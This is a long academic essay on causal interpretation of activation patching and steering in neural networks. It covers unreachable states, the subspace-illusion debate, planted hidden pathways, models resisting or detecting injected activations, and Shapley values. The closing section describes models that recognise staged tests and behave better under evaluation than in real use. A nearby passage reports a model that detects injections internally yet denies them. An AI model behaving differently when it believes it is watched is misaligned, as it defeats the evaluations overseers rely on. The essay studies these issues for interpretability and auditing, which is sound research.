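Adding a steering vector along the first coordinate gives the first result, while rotating the activation gives the last. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, fixing one leaves the other 4,095 unspecified. An instruction that only says to raise truthfulness is therefore too incomplete to test against Woodward's condition. A fully specified edit easily meets the condition, but the counterfactual is then about that edit. It supports a claim about truthfulness only if the edit is a good way of changing truthfulness.

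The theory of causal abstraction, as Millière and Buckner explain, links sets of activations to the variables of a simpler, high-level model. The link holds if intervening on the network always produces results that match those of the corresponding change to the high-level model. This offers a way to check whether every edit that raises "truthfulness" to a given level has the same consequences in this sense. If they all did, it wouldn't matter which edit was used. In large networks, researchers usually find only partial agreement, which they measure as the proportion of interchange interventions that match.

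Millière and Buckner also report an experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas that uses an unreachable state to test a high-level description. The researchers gave a language model two texts about beakers of coloured liquid. In the first text someone drained the first beaker, and in the second text someone drained the second beaker. In the model's encoding of the first text, the researchers replaced the vectors for the initial description of the second beaker with those from the second text. According to Millière and Buckner, the resulting encoding, called C_mix, corresponds to no real text but implicitly represents a situation in which both beakers are empty.

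The model's continuations of C_mix were consistent with two empty beakers more often than its continuations of either original encoding were, though not always. The method failed on a similar network with random weights, which suggests that the edit alone didn't supply the information. A situation with two empty beakers is easy to describe in words, so an encoding can be unreachable even if what it represents is ordinary.

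Millière and Buckner treat this as tentative evidence that the model keeps track of the beakers. They define a cause in terms of a "possible intervention" but don't discuss what "possible" means, or whether the lack of a matching text affects the experiment's status. On Woodward's account, the lack of a matching text doesn't affect it, because the researchers specified which vectors they replaced and the model's code determined what followed.

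### Verdicts for each kind of state

Applying Woodward's condition and independent fixability to the different kinds of unreachable state gives the following results:

| State | Example | Does the patch meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a function's range | A ReLU unit at −2 | Yes, if the program can store and use the value |
| Breaks a rule about a sum | Attention weights that sum to 0.3 | Yes for stored numbers; ambiguous for shares |
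| Contradicts a definition | A residual stream that differs from the sum of its parts | Yes if the program stores the total separately; otherwise only if a part changes too |
| Satisfies the ranges and definitions, but no prompt produces it | A steered vector | Yes |
| Jointly unreachable | h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 in the toy network | Yes |
| Produced only by gibberish | A neuron at a level that no natural text produces | Yes |
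| Reachable but rare | A neuron's response to "exmaple" | Yes |

In the last two cases, a suitable prompt could also produce the state. But changing the prompt changes many other activations, so patching is usually closer to Woodward's idea of an intervention.

### What the written equations leave unsettled

Marcellesi's objection about birth control pills is much weaker for neural networks. His imagined world with different biology corresponds to one where the network has different weights. Suppose we add a unit h3 = x to the toy network, but no later equation uses it. Intervening on h3 would change y in a possible world where the equation for y uses h3, but we can exclude that world without ranking possible worlds or consulting the laws of nature, because we are asking about this program and its equations are written down.

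The written equations also help answer his charge of circularity. We can see from the code that y depends on h1 and h2 but not on h3, so we don't have to settle what causes what before drawing the model.

Still, equations alone don't determine what causes what, as the rearranged equation for the tides in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy showed. We know that h1 affects y because the computer calculates h1 first and then uses it to calculate y. That is a causal fact, so the definition remains circular. Most interpretability researchers can accept this circularity because they want to know which parts of a network affect its output, not to define causation.

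The charge is more troublesome for concepts like truthfulness, because no line of code specifies how truthfulness affects the answer. Researchers have to find this out by experiment, which requires prior reason to think that their edit changes truthfulness without affecting the answer in some other way. As with drug trials, this isn't hopeless, but access to the code isn't enough.

The definition also remains very broad, because a researcher can try any value the program can store and needs only one that changes the output. Bleher observes that interventions on individual neurons show a causal link to all later neurons, which only reproduces the network's architecture. Exceptions include connections with zero weight, but in a typical network nearly every neuron will count as a cause of the output.

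## How an unreachable state can mislead about ordinary operation

A patch that passes Woodward's test supports a claim about what the network would output in the patched state. Researchers usually also want to claim that the part they patched does a certain job when the network runs on real inputs, and this second claim can be false even when the first is true.

Grant and colleagues give a small example in an appendix. A layer computes

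y = h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4

and the network chooses between two classes by the sign of y. On every natural input h1 equals h2, so the two cancel and the average of h3 and h4 decides the class. One natural input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1) and y = −1. If a researcher copies h2 from the second run into the first, the activations become (1, 3, 1, 1) and y becomes −1, just as we would expect if h2 carried the class.

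In that state y would be −1, but h2 doesn't decide the class on real inputs, because h1 always cancels its effect. Under Woodward's definition, h2 is still a direct cause of y, as in the earlier case of two effects that cancel out. So the researcher can correctly call h2 a cause and still be wrong about how the network classifies real inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but patches can mislead in other ways too.

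### How patches leave the natural distribution

Combining parts of two natural states often gives an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r. Take one state at the disc's right-hand edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another at the top, at (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other lands at (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

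√(r² + r²) = √2 r ≈ 1.41r

which is well outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that a set of states contains every such mixture of its members only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. If the set is also convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a ball or a tilted box, some choice of members and coordinates gives a mixture that falls outside, but a particular patch may still land inside.

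To see what happens in language models, they measured three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds a steering vector computed in the usual way, as the difference between two averages.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers then replace the activation with this reconstruction, which is only approximate.
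- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space that seem to encode some variable, and copies only the values along those directions from one run to another. Grant and colleagues tested a version called Boundless DAS.

They applied the first two to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third to a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. For each method they calculated the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the patched activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. In all three cases this was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because a patch can move activations outside the natural distribution without activating anything unusual.

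### A unit that only the patch switches on

Their main example of harmful divergence is a circuit with four activations, h1 to h4, which feed three units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The circuit adds up the three units and assigns class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural states, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Adding the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), should therefore turn B into A.

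| State | h1 to h4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

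The patch makes the circuit classify both B states as A. For the first B state, it does so through a hidden pathway involving u3, which is zero on all four natural states. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced the way the circuit recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues draw this conclusion about the whole patch, but it applies only to the first B state. The second B state gets its score from u1, as the first A state does. Both patched states are unreachable, but only the first uses a hidden pathway.

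They support their conclusion with a further test, which moves each patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A states. The score then falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. But both patched states move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A states. There u1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, u2 receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and u3 receives 1 − 1 = 0, so the midpoint itself scores zero. Every other point on the line scores above zero. The test therefore removes the effect even for the second B state, where no silent unit was involved, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

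Holding u3 at zero during the patched run works better here. The score for the first B state drops from 0.5 to 0, while the score for the second stays at 0.25. In a large model, a researcher wouldn't know in advance which unit to hold.

### Changes that appear only in another context

A patch can also look successful in one context and go wrong in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the network. The network now chooses the class with the highest of three scores, and picks A if A and B tie:

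A: u1 + u2 + 0.5u3

B: 0.25

C: u3 + c − 1

When the context value is 0, the patched first B state gives scores of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for C. The network outputs A, as the researcher intended. But the patch has also raised u3 to 0.5, which raises C's score. At c = 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the network outputs C. No natural state would produce C in that context, because u3 is zero in all of them and C would score −0.1.

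Grant and colleagues say that the patched state gives an unnatural C when c is between 0.75 and 1, but with their own weights the range is wider. In a natural state, C's score is c − 1 and must exceed a competing score of at least 0.25, so natural states give C only when c is above 1.25.

A researcher who ran every experiment with c = 0 would see nothing wrong. In a language model, the context includes the rest of the prompt, so nobody can check every context. Even if a patch has exactly the right effect on one set of prompts, that is weak evidence about what the same edit would do on others.

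### Divergence that does no harm

Some changes to a layer's activations affect nothing later in the network. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum h1 + h2. Adding 3 to h1 and subtracting 3 from h2 may create a state far from any natural one, but the sum and everything the network computes from it stay the same. Such a change lies in the null space of the next layer's weight matrix W, which is the set of changes v for which Wv = 0.

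Grant and colleagues extend the idea to the whole remaining network. A change is behaviourally null for a set of states if adding it to any of them doesn't change the output. They also describe a harmless case that depends on the values involved. Suppose a variable b affects the output only through its sign, and b tends to be large when another variable, a, is large. Copying a small positive b into a run where both are large gives a combination that no input produces, but the output doesn't change because b is still positive.

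Whether divergence from the natural distribution is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a patch raises one weight's contribution to a layer's output by 3 and lowers another's by 3, so the output stays the same. The patch is harmless if the claim is about the layer's output, but not if it is about what each weight contributes. No general list of harmless patches is therefore possible. Researchers sometimes even need to leave the natural distribution, because they show that a direction has no effect by changing the activation along it and checking the result.

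### The subspace illusion

Null directions can cause trouble when a patch combines them with others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation vector. Researchers use it because a model may represent a concept as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they replace the amount of the activation h that lies along v with the amount from another run, h′:

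h ← h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Makelov and colleagues give an example with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h2 + h3

Only h3 carries x to y. The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed but stays at 0 on every input.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h1 and h2.

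1. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).
2. The amounts along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2. They differ by 4/√2, entirely because of h1.
3. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0).
4. The activations become (3, 2, 1), so y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

h3 is still 1, but the variation in h1 has switched on h2, which changed the output. The output is the same as if the researcher had found where the network stores x and replaced it. Patching h1 or h2 alone would not change the output, because h1 has no effect on it and h2 is 0 in both runs.

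Patching h3 also gives y = 5, and Makelov and colleagues regard this patch as the faithful one. But it sets the activations to (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, since every input makes h1 and h3 equal. This state is √8 (about 2.8) from the nearest state an input can produce, farther than the misleading patch's √6 (about 2.4). So we can't identify the misleading patch by checking whether it created an unreachable state, or how far away that state was.

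### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the name circuit that Kadu and colleagues studied. If a sentence mentions Mary and John at a store and then breaks off as John gives milk to someone, the model should complete it with "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Mover heads use this to copy the other name. Earlier researchers had found that the layer 8 MLP, which sits between these two groups of heads, contributes little.

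They used DAS to search for a direction in that MLP layer that would make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, that each patch removes. A figure above 100 per cent means the patch reverses the preference on average.

| What the patch copies | MLP layer | Residual stream |
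|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying one direction in the MLP layer has a large effect, although copying the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the effect disappears when the researchers remove the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the output. The residual-stream direction still has its effect after the same removal. In that case, the researchers had to define "disconnected" by what the Name Mover heads read, because no direction there is disconnected from everything that follows.

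The researchers expect such directions to be common. The MLP layer has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. Some of these will usually vary with whatever information the stream carries. The layer can also write to almost any direction in the stream, including ones it doesn't normally write to. DAS only needs to combine a disconnected direction that varies with the information and a direction that has this unusual effect on the stream. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the original direction is unlikely to reflect something the layer had learned to do.

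The same mechanism may explain why editing a fact can work even in layers that don't seem to store it. Earlier research found this with ROME, a method that changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are often nearly equivalent to a patch along one direction, so an edit can succeed by creating a new route to the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

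### Whether it is an illusion at all

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good explanation may involve such directions. In their view, Makelov et al. discovered a fact about how networks distribute information.

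Their main argument is that the test for the illusion also rejects the direction everyone agrees is correct. In the copying network, they split the h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5. This is 20 per cent of the intended change, so by the test's logic h3 is an illusion.

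This is a good objection to the test in that network, but the result depends on whether the connected part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, although the usual patching formula requires a direction of length 1. They note that rescaling would make the apparent illusion even larger. In the copying network, rescaling has the opposite effect. The rescaled direction points along (0, 2, 1), the weights that produce the output, so patching along it always gives the other run's output, 5. The misleading direction has the same connected part up to scale, so it also gives 5 after rescaling, and it keeps 40 per cent of its effect without rescaling. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the misleading one, with or without rescaling.

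The problem arises because the copying network has only one output, and so only one connected direction. In GPT-2 the connected directions span 768 dimensions, and the test does give different results for the MLP layer and the residual stream. The test is still only one piece of evidence, and the experiment with random weights and the failure of the whole-layer patch don't depend on it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that interchange interventions stay within the activations that real inputs produce. This is true when a researcher copies a whole vector, but patching along one direction can create a state that no real input produces, such as (1, 0, 5).

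Researchers also disagree about how much the MLP direction affects the model's output. Patching it changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the log-odds measure can exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the measure falls by about half although the probability has barely changed. But GPT-2's initial preference for the right name is much stronger than in that example, at about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7 per cent of that preference in log-odds would leave it at roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply to such worries that several components in this circuit contribute to the choice of name, so one that removes half the preference would look important.

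Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. In that experiment, DAS learned a direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. Many directions could make the model return one particular answer, so finding one is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts in general.

The deeper dispute is over which parts of a network to treat as units. We can describe the copying network's activations using h1 + h2 and h2 − h1 in place of h1 and h2. Its output is then x − x + x, where the first x comes from h1 + h2, the supposedly illusory direction. Patching that direction changes the first x to x′, so the output becomes x′ − x + x = x′. In this description, h1 + h2 carries the input even before patching, and h2 − h1 happens to cancel it.

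Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in their small network. In GPT-2, they argue, a similar redescription would have to mix attention heads with an MLP layer, and there is independent evidence that these have different functions. They also think it unlikely that strong effects would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. This seems right, particularly given the result with random weights. The patch establishes that some direction in the MLP layer could change the answer, but the whole-layer patch is evidence against the claim that the layer passes information about the order of the names to the Name Mover heads. Wu and colleagues' own experiments are further evidence against that claim, since the best direction changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of cases in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer.

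The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues.

### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Neither side could say how often a successful patch in a real model depends on a hidden pathway, because nobody knew which patches did. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit measures the network's activity in some direction and subtracts a threshold slightly higher than the largest value on any of their test prompts. The result is negative on all of those prompts, so a ReLU sets it to zero and the model answers them exactly as before. To test whether a patch relied on the added pathways, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and reran the patch.

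One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Among patches that produced the intended pronoun, they checked whether distance from natural activations identified those that used a planted pathway. The score was how often a patch that used one was farther away than a patch that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Two common measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the patches that worked for the wrong reason were, if anything, closer to natural states, as in the copying network. On the other task, subject-verb agreement, the same measures never scored above 0.62.

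This weakens a common defence of patching experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which uses the defence carefully, patched and steered Gemma 3 at two neighbouring token positions. The activations moved about equally far from their usual values at both positions, yet the effects on the model's stated confidence were very different. General disruption therefore can't explain the effect. But a hidden pathway at one of the positions could, since it may need only a small change in the right direction.

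Combining distance with the size of the effect doesn't solve the problem either. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) labels a distant patch "pernicious" if it has a substantial effect and "harmless" if it doesn't. A patch that works through the ordinary mechanism should have a substantial effect, so this rule can label a good experiment pernicious. It can also label a dormant change harmless when its effect appears only with another prompt.

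Liu and Chen found that DAS is especially likely to exploit hidden pathways. They trained it on models with planted pathways that showed up as unusual activity in individual neurons. In 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task, most of the effect came from those pathways. DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answer, and its usual training objective does not favour the route the model normally takes.

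These results show what happens when a model contains a convenient hidden pathway, but not how common such models are. To investigate that, Liu and Chen reran successful patches in unmodified models while keeping each later neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. A patch that fails under this limit probably depended on unusual activity. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of the patches failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successful verb-agreement patches failed when Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the directions that seemed to carry the real signal.

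The low figure for the smaller models is only partly reassuring, because the test misses many pathways in which every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual. Jointly unreachable states can easily activate such pathways. The Qwen figure comes from a search that Liu and Chen deliberately pushed away from the ordinary mechanism, so it isn't an estimate for typical patches.

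### Whether models react to injected activations

A model might also respond to the injection itself. If part of the model detects a foreign vector and reacts to it, the edited run includes a process that ordinary runs lack, and a researcher could mistake the effects of that process for the effects of the injected concept.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, observed behaviour that looks like this. They asked models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while the steering was still on. The model restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of steered answers, compared with less than 1 per cent for four smaller models.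 There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering.

The large model's own off-topic text is enough to explain why it restarts, without assuming that it detected the steering. McKenzie and colleagues also copied the beginnings of the off-topic answers into runs with no steering. The model then restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the matching steered runs, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The same process can therefore occur in ordinary operation, when a suitable text sets it off.

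It is less clear why answers improve after the restart. McKenzie and colleagues scored how well steered answers stayed on the subject, out of 100. Answers with no helpful text before them scored 8.7, those that followed an on-topic passage scored 30.4, and those that continued from the model's own correction scored 54.5. On-topic text thus explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance to steering, or from "wait, that's wrong" being more useful context than an ordinary on-topic passage.

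Other experiments give better evidence of internal detection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a researcher told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then injected a vector for a concept such as text in capital letters. The model sometimes reported the injection immediately and named the concept, before the vector had affected any text it could have inferred this from. The explanation that fits the restarts therefore doesn't apply here.

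*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces this ability in open models to a two-stage circuit. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to changes in many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The circuit is absent from base models, which have not been further trained to act as chatbots. If the early features are inactive in ordinary runs, the circuit is a hidden pathway that nobody deliberately created.

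A model may also detect an injected concept without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that a concept had been injected, even though its residual stream contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate of reported injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Much like a dormant change, the same kind of injection can therefore seem to go unnoticed with one prompt and produce a report with another.

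These models were answering questions about injections, so the results don't show whether similar circuits interfere when a researcher patches a landmark or a name. They also don't suggest that models detect unreachability as such. By Mishra and colleagues' theorems, almost every steered state is unreachable, yet most injections produce no visible reaction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injections, and the best caught 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. But the models missed vectors made by other methods unless these pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, even though vectors in other directions create equally unreachable states. Steering also affected the trained models more than the originals on tests of factual accuracy and safety, so detection didn't help them resist it.

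## What only unreachable states can show

Unreachable states can activate hidden pathways, but a short proof shows that if researchers avoided these states, patching would teach them nothing about a model's output that they couldn't learn from ordinary runs.

Let H(s) be the complete state of a transformer at some layer when it runs on input s, meaning the residual stream vectors at every token position. Let G be everything the network computes after that layer. The later layers use nothing except H(s), so the output on s is G(H(s)). A patch replaces H(s) with another state, H\*. If some input s′ produces that state, then H\* = H(s′), and therefore

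G(H\*) = G(H(s′))

The right-hand side is the model's output on s′, which the researcher could have found by running the model on s′ without a patch.

We can therefore learn more from a patch than from another input only if no input produces the complete patched state. Each part of that state may be reachable on its own, as in the Louvre patch, but the combination must be unreachable. An unreachable state isn't always informative, since the patch may change only something that later layers don't use. A tiny departure from H(s′) isn't enough either, because the network is continuous and would give almost the same output as on s′.

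The proof covers only the next token. If the model continues generating text, it processes each new token from the first layer upwards, and the layers below the patch still use vectors from the original prompt. A model with a complete Louvre state patched in at layer 10 would therefore predict the same next token as on the Louvre prompt, but the tokens after that could differ.

### Parts that always vary together

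Suppose three networks each copy the input x, which is 0 or 1, into both h1 and h2, and differ only in how they compute the output y.

| Final step | y when x = 0 | y when x = 1 | y when x = 0 and h1 is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = h2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y = (h1 + h2)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three networks have the same activations and output on every input. We couldn't tell which network we had from a complete recording of both runs, but we could by setting its activations to a single jointly unreachable state.

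The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about systems of equations. Suppose that Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y, leaving out the error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X, which fits the same observations but leaves out Y's effect on Z. If we set Y to 0 while X is 1, the original equation gives Z = 1 and the substituted one gives Z = 7.

In the three networks, the patch shows which activation supplies the output on real inputs, because the final step does the same arithmetic in the edited run as in the unedited one. The earlier toy network, with its ReLU term, doesn't meet that condition. There the same edit gives 6, which shows only what the network's parts would do in states that may never arise.

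Changing correlated activations separately is most useful when the correlation might not hold on new inputs. Suppose every long review in a model's training data is favourable, so an activation for length always rises with an activation for praise. Whether the model uses length or praise to judge if a customer is happy makes no difference until someone writes a long complaint. The complaint can then raise the length activation without the praise activation, a state that was unreachable on the training data.

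### Effects that cancel

Woodward's example of two routes that cancel has the general form

Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

so that Y = (a + bc)X. If a = −bc, Y is 0 whatever X is. The earlier example had a = 2, b = 2 and c = −1. When X is 3, the direct route adds 6 to Y and the route through Z subtracts 6.

The researcher has to patch X and hold Z fixed to reveal the two routes from X to Y, because neither a new input nor a patch to X alone will reveal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls X a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. A total cause would change Y even when everything downstream was free to respond.

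This finding is about the network's internal computation in ordinary operation, not its outputs on real inputs. Whenever X is 3, the network adds 6 and subtracts 6, whether or not anyone edits it. The finding would matter to an engineer who wanted to shrink the network by deleting Z, because Y would then start to follow X.

Redundancy can hide a cause's effect, as cancellation can. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a gene complex G1 produces a trait while another, G2, is inactive. If a geneticist inactivates G1, G2 switches on and produces the trait instead, so G1 seems to do nothing. The geneticist can test for this by holding G2 inactive while varying G1. The trait then appears and disappears with G1. The geneticist can also inactivate G1 and vary G2 independently.

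If G2 always switches on when G1 is off, both are inactive only when someone intervenes. The trait is absent in that state, so we can conclude that G1 normally produces it, which is a fact about ordinary operation. Together with the other results, the trait's absence also shows that G2 can serve as a backup. In an organism whose G1 never fails, this second conclusion is a fact only about the mechanism, not its ordinary operation.

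### Actual and potential difference-makers

In *Causes That Make a Difference*, the philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters (2007) drew a related distinction between actual and potential difference-makers. Roughly, X is an actual difference-maker for Y in a population if Y actually varies across the population and the actual variation in X explains at least part of that variation. X is merely a potential difference-maker if Y would change if X varied in the right way, but X's actual variation explains none of the differences in Y.

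One of his examples is how cells use the enzyme RNA polymerase to copy DNA into RNA. Interfering with the DNA or the enzyme would change the RNA. But in a bacterial cell the same kind of enzyme copies many different stretches of DNA, so the differences between the resulting RNA molecules come from the DNA, and the enzyme is only a potential difference-maker for the RNA sequence.

For a neural network, the population is a set of inputs. Suppose that

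y = 3h1 + 100h2

and that h1 is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the rest, while h2 is always 0. Setting h2 to 1 changes the output by 100, and changing h1 from 0 to 1 changes it by only 3. A researcher who ranked components by the effect of patching them would put h2 far ahead, although h1 accounts for all the variation in the output on real inputs. On Woodward's definition both are causes. Waters's distinction is a good way to shorten the very long list of causes that Woodward's definition gives for a network, provided we remember that the shorter list belongs to a particular set of inputs. New prompts on which h2 varied would make it an actual difference-maker too.

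So patching a network into an unreachable state shows, at most, that a component is a potential difference-maker. To show that it is an actual one, the researcher also has to record how the component varies in unedited runs. Recordings alone aren't enough either, because when h1 and h2 always agree, only an unreachable state where they differ can show which one's variation affects the output.

Waters's distinction doesn't quite match the one between ordinary operation and mechanism. In the cancellation example, X isn't an actual difference-maker for Y, because Y never varies, but both routes are active on every input where X isn't 0.

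### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain a model's predictions by its inputs rather than its activations have had much the same dispute. Many use Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are input features, and the payout is the model's prediction minus its average prediction.

Let v(S) be the output we expect when we know only the features in the set S. With two features, the Shapley value of x1 is

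φ1 = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

This is the average of what x1 adds when we learn it first and what it adds when we already know x2. The value of x2 has the same form with the labels swapped.

Suppose a model computes f = x1 from two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the data and are equally likely to be 0 or 1. We want to explain its output at (1, 1). The expected output is 0.5 before we know either input, and 1 once we know that x1 is 1. The dispute is over v({2}), the expected output when we know only that x2 is 1.

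Conditional Shapley values average over the real inputs with x2 = 1. All of these have x1 = 1, so v({2}) is 1. Interventional Shapley values set x2 to 1 but still draw x1 from its usual distribution. Half the time the model runs on (0, 1), an input that never occurs, and v({2}) is 0.5.

| Method | v({2}) | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 | ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 |
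| Interventional | 0.5 | ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish a program's inputs from the features of the world that those inputs describe. The features may be linked, but anyone can set the inputs to any values, and f's output does not depend on x2. The conditional version also gives the same answer for any two models that agree on the data, so it can't distinguish f = x1 from g = x2. Recordings had the same limitation with the three networks.

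In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye and colleagues (2020) object that interventional values depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs and can hide its reliance on a sensitive attribute. Suppose x1 is an applicant's postcode and x2 is their ethnic group. If the two always match, a model that uses only the postcode splits applicants exactly by ethnic group, but the interventional value of ethnic group is 0.

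The objection about unrealistic inputs is just as serious, as we can see by treating the toy network's h1 and h2 as the inputs x1 and x2:

f = x1 + 10 × ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

On real data this still equals x1, so the conditional values at (1, 1) remain 0.25 and 0.25. But f(1, 0) is 6, which raises v({1}) to 3.5. The interventional values become 1.75 for x1 and −1.25 for x2. If we change the factor of 10 to 1,000, they become 125.5 and −125, although the model's predictions on real data haven't changed.

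In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know which inputs the model responds to, so interventional values are more useful. A biologist studying which genes are associated with a drug response wants to learn about the data, so conditional values are more useful because they spread the credit among genes that vary together. This seems right, but interventional values help the loan applicant only if they can change one feature without the other. If the features are tied together in real life as well as in the data, nobody can follow advice based on (1, 0).

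### Stimulating a brain

Neuroscientists face this problem without being able to read the equations. Neurons tend to vary together, so the activity of a large group stays within a small part of the space of conceivable patterns. This part is often called a manifold. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) set out a geometric way to interpret experiments that do or don't respect these natural patterns. Stimulating many neurons at once with light or an electrode may produce a pattern the brain never generates. If the animal's behaviour then changes, the experiment shows that the neurons can affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the brain normally uses them in that way. An experiment that keeps to natural patterns avoids this problem, but it can't separate the effects of neurons that normally vary together.

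### Steering a model away from recognising a test

AI developers test models in staged scenarios before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors want to know what it would do if it didn't recognise the test. Changing the prompt isn't an ideal way to find out, because the details that make a scenario look staged are often the ones that make it tempting or dangerous. Some auditors therefore keep the prompt and use steering to suppress the activations associated with recognising a test. If the model then behaves worse, a natural interpretation is that this is how it behaves when unobserved.

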